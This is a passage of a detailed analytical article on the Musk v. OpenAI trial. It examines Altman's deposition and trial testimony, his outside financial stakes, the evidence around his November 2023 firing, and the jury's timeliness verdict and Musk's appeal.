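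The complaint supports its claim that OpenAI had emptied the charity by comparing the $44,485 in revenue on the nonprofit's 2022 tax return with the $1.6 billion that OpenAI as a whole reportedly took in a year later. But annual revenue is a poor measure of what the nonprofit still had, because its control of the business and its claim on profits above the caps could be worth a great deal without producing any income that year.

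In 2025 the nonprofit exchanged that claim for ordinary shares worth $130 billion, more than any donor had given it. OpenAI says the foundation is on track to become "the best resourced non-profit in history". It is hard to judge whether the exchange was fair, because the old claim would have been worth most if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable. Microsoft gave up its capped returns and received a 27 per cent stake, worth $135 billion at the same valuation. Under the old terms, it could have received at most about $104 billion on its three main investments, after the 2025 increase. This comparison is rough because it uses the current price of the shares but the largest possible future payments under the old terms. Still, it suggests that removing the caps was valuable to Microsoft.

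These sums are all based on a $500 billion valuation of OpenAI, which Altman was cautious about in his deposition. Asked whether he personally agreed with the figure, he called it the "willing buyer-willing seller market price" and said he would not dispute it. When the lawyer pressed him to set aside his faith in buyers and sellers, Altman said that as an outside investor he would "absolutely love" to buy shares at a $300 billion valuation, or somewhat higher. At $500 billion, he would start to say that "things need to go right, but could be".

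That valuation is closer to the one from OpenAI's bankers than to the market price. During the negotiations over the PBC, Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, valued the company at $353 billion, while Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, estimated between $122 billion and $177 billion, according to the filings GeekWire reviewed. Altman had a reason to give a low figure under oath, because Musk was seeking up to $134 billion in damages and a high valuation made the defendants' alleged gains look larger. But OpenAI also depended on investors who were willing to pay the higher price, which gave him a reason to support it.

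### Altman's stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI

Musk's lawyer also asked Altman in the deposition whether he had personally invested in companies backed by Y Combinator while he worked there. Altman said he had, but could not list them from memory. He said some had done business with OpenAI. When the lawyer asked which, he answered, "Our conflicts committee keeps track of all this and could tell you." He then named Reddit. He added that OpenAI had "not yet done business with Helion", a company developing nuclear fusion power, but intended to "if the technology works".

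OpenAI had signed an agreement with Helion in 2024, before the deposition. At trial, Altman told the jury that the agreement gave OpenAI the opportunity to buy power in future, and that OpenAI had never bought or received any, according to GeekWire. His deposition answer on Helion is accurate only if "done business" means buying electricity and doesn't include signing an agreement about buying it.

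Altman owned about a third of Helion, a stake worth roughly $1.65 billion in late 2025. He invested $375 million in 2021 and chaired the board until March 2026. He testified that he had consistently recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion, which he said covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". That leaves out much of what happens between those two steps. He also acknowledged spending "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI on securing energy and computing power. He had been doing that work while he chaired the board of Helion, a possible supplier.

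The complaint made broader allegations, many of them "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believed them but could not yet prove them. It alleged that Altman and companies he controls owned 7.6 per cent of Reddit, and that his stake gained $69 million when Reddit's shares rose after its May 2024 deal with OpenAI. It also alleged that he caused OpenAI to sign a $51 million deal in 2019 with the chip company Rain AI, in which he held a significant interest, and that he held 15 per cent of the device maker Humane through holding companies. According to the complaint, OpenAI chose Stripe to process its payments while Altman and Brockman both had significant stakes in Stripe.

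Altman confirmed at trial that he had a $600 million stake in Stripe and was an investor in Reddit and the chip maker Cerebras, all of which have deals with OpenAI, according to *Elon Musk Had 'Hair-Raising' Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*. Financial disclosures in the case put his holdings in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. The disclosures show that he had a personal financial interest in OpenAI's partners, but not that he arranged the deals to enrich himself.

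Altman did take part in the negotiations with Reddit. He testified that the $200 million data deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that OpenAI's board asked him to be involved because he had the most context. If the board did ask him, that is a better defence against the charge that he concealed his role than against the charge that he had a conflict of interest.

The main defence against questions about Altman's stakes was that he had recused himself. A Helion spokesperson also said this, and said he left Helion's board so that Helion and OpenAI could explore working together. OpenAI's general reply to the lawsuit, that Musk had wanted a for-profit under his own control, does not answer those questions. On 8 May 2026, four days before Altman testified, the House Oversight Committee wrote to him asking for documents on how OpenAI handled potential conflicts, and cited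 Helion.

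## The November 2023 firing and the use of the deposition at trial

On 16 November 2023 four OpenAI directors signed a document removing Altman as chief executive and naming Murati as his interim replacement, according to Field's *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (2026). The four were Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer company Quora. They announced the decision the next day, saying Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Within days they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, and more than 750 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. Altman returned five days after the firing, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

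### Altman's account of being fired

None of the Altman deposition answers that Heath printed are about the firing. Heath had reported closely on those days and chose his extracts with them in mind, but he quotes Toner, McCauley and Sutskever on the firing instead. Musk's lawyers could have asked Altman about it, because a magistrate judge had ruled that the termination was relevant, as lawyers on both sides acknowledged at Sutskever's deposition. Any answers he gave may still be under seal, or neither side may have filed those pages. Altman's known testimony about the firing comes from the trial, two and a half years after it happened.

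Altman told the jury on 12 May 2026 that the news of his firing completely shocked him. Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom that the directors said he had not been consistently candid and would not explain why. When they told him they would announce the firing in a blog post, he called that "a terrible way to execute it", and they answered that it was too late to stop.

Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and that he felt bad about "the misunderstandings" (California Insider). Under cross-examination, he would not concede that the board had fired him for lying and attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, The Mendocino Voice reported. He also doubted that a lack of candour was "the full reason", because the directors "asked me to come back the next morning", according to the Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty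 in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026).

A text message from the time gives that last point some support. Early on Monday 20 November, Altman asked Murati why the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back", so he is unlikely to have invented the claim for the trial. But the directors could have wanted him back to stop the company collapsing and still believed he had misled them. On Sunday they had issued a statement blaming his "lack of transparency", and Murati told him that night that they had walked her through "all the reasons and the issues with you".

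Altman testified that he was tempted to go to Microsoft and do pure research, and that he would have had "a much easier life" there. His texts show that he was also bargaining. He told Murati that he and Nadella had rejected a "configuration" D'Angelo was trying to get the board to accept, and that they needed to prepare for "plan b". Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, calculated for Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested stake.

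Molo showed the jury other texts from that weekend, in which Altman, Nadella and Bret Taylor, the technology executive who became the new board's chair, discussed who should sit on it. Altman replied that he had needed such reassurances before returning, and that the old board had appointed the new members, according to *Elon Musk Had 'Hair-Raising' Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*. His answer is compatible with the texts, since departing directors can formally appoint people the returning chief executive has already approved. Lopatto (2026) reported that Nadella testified that Microsoft had put forward 14 names and that only one, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, joined. This is evidence against Microsoft having picked the board, but not much evidence about Altman's own influence.

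### What the other witnesses saw and what they heard

Sutskever made the most detailed accusation against Altman in a 52-page memo. He accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. In his deposition, Sutskever said the independent directors had asked for the memo, most likely through D'Angelo. He sent it to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley as a disappearing email. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

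Under questioning by Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, Sutskever admitted that he had checked little of the memo himself. He said most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. The memo claimed that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it.

Another accusation was about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI released in November 2023, had to go before the deployment safety board, a panel that reviewed models before release. McCauley agreed in her deposition that Altman had falsely said the legal department told him no review was necessary, and said she had seen screenshots "to that effect". The memo accused him of lying to Murati about the opinion of Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer. So Murati had dealt with Altman directly, while McCauley and Sutskever relied on material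 from others. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, and did not know whether the model was eventually reviewed or whether Altman had supported a review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but when Eddy asked whether new facts had changed his view, he said no.

Murati's deposition, which the jury watched on video, supports the complaint about how Altman treated his executives. Asked whether he was candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and said "not always", according to Futurism's *Under Oath* (2026). She also said that he had undermined her and pitted executives against each other. Her account is firsthand, and she had apparently given Altman a written list of complaints in September 2022, more than a year before the firing, so she did not make them up to justify it. She called her concerns "completely management related",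 which is a narrower charge than lying about safety. Altman told the jury that he was not aware of what Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley had said about him but did not agree with it.

McCauley agreed that six incidents had contributed to the firing, in most cases with little more than "yes", so the wording of the list is largely the questioner's. Apart from GPT-4 Turbo, they were:

- Altman's slowness over adding an AI safety expert to the board
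- his claim that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4
- a test of GPT-4 in India without the board's review, which he did not disclose
- his failure to tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release
- his false report that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board.

McCauley knew firsthand how the search for directors had gone, whether anyone had told her about ChatGPT, and what she had said about Toner. In her printed answers, she does not explain how she learned about the Indian test or the GPT-4 enhancements. She also described a "culture of lying" among staff, but said this "was being reported to me". KTVU reported that when Molo told Altman she had accused him of creating a "toxic culture of lying", he answered that he was "not aware of it in those words". The word "toxic" is not in the passage Heath printed, so Altman may have been literally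 correct, but he did not address the accusation.

The ChatGPT incident has the best support. Toner said in her deposition that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. Zilis, who was also a director then, testified at trial that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern", according to Lopatto. Zilis was close to Musk, but Toner's account does not depend on hers. The incident shows that Altman kept the board poorly informed, which is a less serious charge than deceiving it.

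Toner also testified about the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in young companies and gave them help from OpenAI's engineers. She said other guests at a dinner had asked D'Angelo how the fund worked. D'Angelo then emailed the board, and in the exchange that followed, the directors learned that Altman owned the fund. Toner objected that he had not disclosed this although he was supposedly an independent director, meaning one with no financial interest in OpenAI.

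Altman told the jury he never received any money from the fund. He said he had held the controlling position temporarily because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity, and giving it to anyone else would have had "adverse tax consequences". This reasonably answers the suspicion that he was enriching himself, but it does not explain why he had not told the directors. His independence was also open to question because he has an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, which he confirmed at trial, according to Bloomberg. Molo challenged him for not mentioning such an interest when he told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity.

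Toner had taken part in most of what she described about board appointments. The directors had considered adding the AI safety specialists Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. She agreed that Altman was "dragging his feet" and said that he contributed significantly to the deadlock and generally proposed candidates from commercial start-ups. Altman could have preferred such candidates in good faith, and at trial he said that he and the board had "a big difference of opinion".

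His attempt to remove D'Angelo is harder to explain that way. In April 2023 he emailed the board that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large because Quora's product Poe used language models from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner said the board had already agreed that a conflict was unacceptable only if a director was closely involved with a company training its own frontier models, which Quora was not doing. She said Altman promised her by phone to discuss the problem with D'Angelo first. She later heard that he either never did so or complained only that Poe used models from Anthropic, a rival lab. Toner received the email and took part in the call, but her account of what Altman told D'Angelo is second-hand, and her view that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" is an inference.

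She also recalled that Altman wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of Will Hurd, a politician he expected to return to the board. He dropped the idea when Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo called it inappropriate.

OpenAI's lawyers tried to discredit the board as well as its evidence. Eddy asked Sutskever about an article Toner had published in October 2023, which he remembered as praising Anthropic. He thought the article was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and had at one point supported removing her from the board. He also said the board had rushed the firing because it lacked experience. At trial, Nadella called the board "sort of amateur city" because it would not tell him why it had fired Altman.

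Sutskever testified in his deposition that he later withdrew his support for the firing "[b]ecause I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed". His change of mind is sometimes taken as a retraction, but he repeated at trial that Altman had a pattern of lying. At the deposition, Molo had looked for a financial motive by asking what Sutskever's shares were worth, and Sutskever's lawyer told him not to give a figure. Lightcap's two estimates put the stake at $4 billion. Sutskever said he had not been worried about losing it.

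Murati wanted Altman back for similar reasons. She testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a trustworthy process. She was the first to sign the employees' letter demanding a reversal, though she had supplied much of the evidence against him. Toner complained that Murati waited "to see which way the wind would blow" without realising "that she was the wind".

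### How Musk's lawyers could use the deposition

Because Altman was an opposing party, Rule 32(a)(3) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allowed Musk's lawyers to read or play any otherwise admissible part of his deposition at trial, even while he sat in the courtroom. A party can play an ordinary witness's deposition only in limited circumstances, for instance if the witness lives more than 100 miles from the court. The jury could treat Altman's answers as evidence of what happened, not only as material to challenge his credibility, because the rule against hearsay does not cover an opponent's own statements. OpenAI's lawyers had no equivalent right to play favourable parts of their own client's deposition.

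Rule 32(a)(6) gives some protection against selective quotation. If one side introduces part of a deposition, the other side can require it to introduce any other part that "in fairness" the jury should consider at the same time. The witness does not have that right. A cross-examiner does not have to show a witness the earlier statement, although the opposing lawyer can ask to see it.

### Molo's question about Tesla

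Molo began his cross-examination by asking Altman, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman said he believed so. News reports differ on some of his next answers. The Daily Journal reported that he said the jury should believe him, while KTVU reported that he declined to tell jurors what to think. Molo then spent more than ten minutes going through people who had called Altman dishonest, until Gonzalez Rogers wanted him to move on. She reminded jurors that "lawyers' questions are not evidence".

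The deposition came up in connection with Tesla. That morning, Altman had testified under questioning from William Savitt that Musk thought the "best path" was for OpenAI to become part of Tesla. Savitt showed the jury messages from Musk's chief of staff, Sam Teller. In one, Teller wrote that Musk was still open to Altman joining Tesla's board "as part of this". In another, he wrote that Musk would build a stronger AI team at Tesla whatever happened to OpenAI, which Altman took as a "lightweight threat".

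Molo accused Altman of lying about whether Musk had tried to fold OpenAI into Tesla. In his deposition, according to Lopatto's paraphrase, Altman had said he was "not sure one way or the other." Altman asked Molo to scroll up so he could see the context. Molo refused, and a juror smiled.

Lopatto did not quote the deposition question, so it is unclear how damaging the contradiction was. If Molo's team had asked whether Musk ever proposed a merger, Altman was far more certain at trial than at his deposition the year before. If they had asked about a particular conversation or date, there may have been no conflict. Altman could also have refreshed his memory from the documents, though his own side had been dismissive when Zilis gave that explanation. Eddy told her, "Your long-lost memories have since been recovered," after she said that reviewing documents had helped her recall messages she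 could not remember at her deposition.

The contradiction hurt Altman's credibility more than it hurt OpenAI's account of events, because other evidence showed that Musk's camp wanted the merger. In one email, Zilis wrote that "Tesla solves the funding issue immediately". Sutskever testified that a takeover by Tesla would "kill a dream".

Lopatto expected Savitt to return to the passage when his turn came, but neither Lopatto nor the Daily Journal reported that he did. Savitt may have thought the Tesla answer too minor to revisit, or the missing context may not have helped. He turned to texts from October 2022 in which Musk called OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft a "bait and switch". Altman had replied that "this feels bad" and offered Musk equity, and Molo had earlier asked whether that was a bribe. Altman now said that he had assumed Musk already knew about Microsoft, and that Musk had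 left the other founders "for dead". Lopatto's running account of Altman's testimony mentions no other passage from his deposition and no video of it, although jurors watched recorded testimony from Murati, Toner and Teller.

### The verdict and the appeal

Molo made Altman's credibility a large part of his closing argument, and Eddy replied that Musk was the one with "the credibility problem", according to The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026). OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May to find that Musk had sued too late, and that Gonzalez Rogers adopted their advisory verdict as the court's own. Because of that finding, the jurors did not have to decide which man was more credible. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims as untimely. The claim against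 Microsoft also failed because it depended on a breach by OpenAI.

A late claim fails even if every allegation in it is true, so the jury only had to decide the timing. The trial spent so much time on the November 2023 firing partly because Musk named it as the moment he became convinced he had been swindled. The defence pointed to much earlier dates, and jurors could reach their verdict from Musk's own words without believing anything Altman said. Microsoft's lawyer Russell Cohen ended his closing argument by telling jurors to "remember the tweet", a 2020 post in which Musk wrote that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

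Altman's testimony that he kept Musk informed was relevant to the timing of Musk's claims. Some jurors may have believed it, but the verdict does not show whether they did. Eddy later said the evidence showed that Musk's claims were late and lacked merit, and that "the jury agreed". But the jury did not rule on the merits, as Fortune (2026) noted.

Musk said he would appeal and accused Judge Gonzalez Rogers of using the jury as "a fig leaf", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. She suggested an appeal would be difficult. Appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and the date Musk learned of the alleged breach is largely a question of fact. He also needed permission to appeal immediately, because the second phase of the case was unfinished. By 22 May he had asked for permission and OpenAI had opposed it.

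In that phase, the judge had refused to dismiss OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk and his AI company, xAI, but by late May had not ruled on OpenAI's motion to dismiss Musk's remaining claims. Swift and Wilts (2026) reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that Musk won an order on 10 July that could lead the court to consider his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft. They described Gonzalez Rogers as sceptical of those claims. It is unclear how far either the appeal or the antitrust claims had progressed by December 2026.
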